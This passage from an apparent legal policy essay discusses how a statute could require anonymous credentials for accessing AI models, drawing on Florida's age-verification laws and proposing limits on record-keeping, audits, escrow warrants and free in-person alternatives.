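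These measures limit abuse of the permission, but users would still need it to speak. The village permits in *Watchtower* were free and routine, and the Supreme Court still struck down the ordinance. Opponents could object to the need for permission under both universal rules, so the objection gives Congress no reason to prefer names. It is much weaker against the high-risk tier rule, because most users could speak without asking permission.

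### What a statute would need

The credential rule would have to require companies to accept credentials. Florida Statutes' *Age verification for online access to materials harmful to minors* (2024) provides a model. It requires covered sites to offer both anonymous and standard age verification and let visitors choose between them. The state can seek up to $50,000 per violation. An AI law could give users the same choice and forbid companies from giving worse service to people who use a credential.

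The law would also need to limit record-keeping. Florida's companion section, *Anonymous age verification* (2025), bars the outside company that checks a visitor's age from keeping the identifying information, sharing it or using it for anything else. Agency guidance may provide less protection. In EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026), three advocacy groups complained that a Federal Trade Commission policy statement "sets a weak federal floor" for handling such data.

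Audits could undo these limits. Bellovin expects regulators to demand logs from issuers, probably including names, addresses and the documents people presented. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) argues that age-check laws create legal pressures that make users traceable again, regardless of the cryptography. The AVPA considers regular audits the way to keep providers honest. Congress could address both concerns by having auditors test the system with sample accounts. The AI company would then need to record only that it had received a valid proof, and the issuer only that it had issued a credential.

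The issuer should be separate from the AI company, and neither should be able to match its records with the other's. Florida requires the checker to be an independent, nongovernmental company but does not expressly prevent it from learning which site a visitor wants to use. If Congress copied the nongovernmental requirement, it might exclude state motor vehicle offices as issuers.

If the law included escrow, it should require a warrant for a particular account, based on probable cause. Zhang and Bellovin point to the federal Wiretap Act, which limits wiretaps to listed crimes and to cases where ordinary investigation has failed or is unlikely to work. They would also let each of the three organizations in their system challenge a request. That would matter because the user would probably not learn of the request in time to object.

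Finally, people without a credential would need another way to get access. A library or post office could check alternative evidence in person and hand out single-use codes for free. Congress could also let people without a credential use the model with its ordinary safeguards, and require proof only for the riskier capabilities. For those users, the credential rule would work much like the high-risk tier rule.
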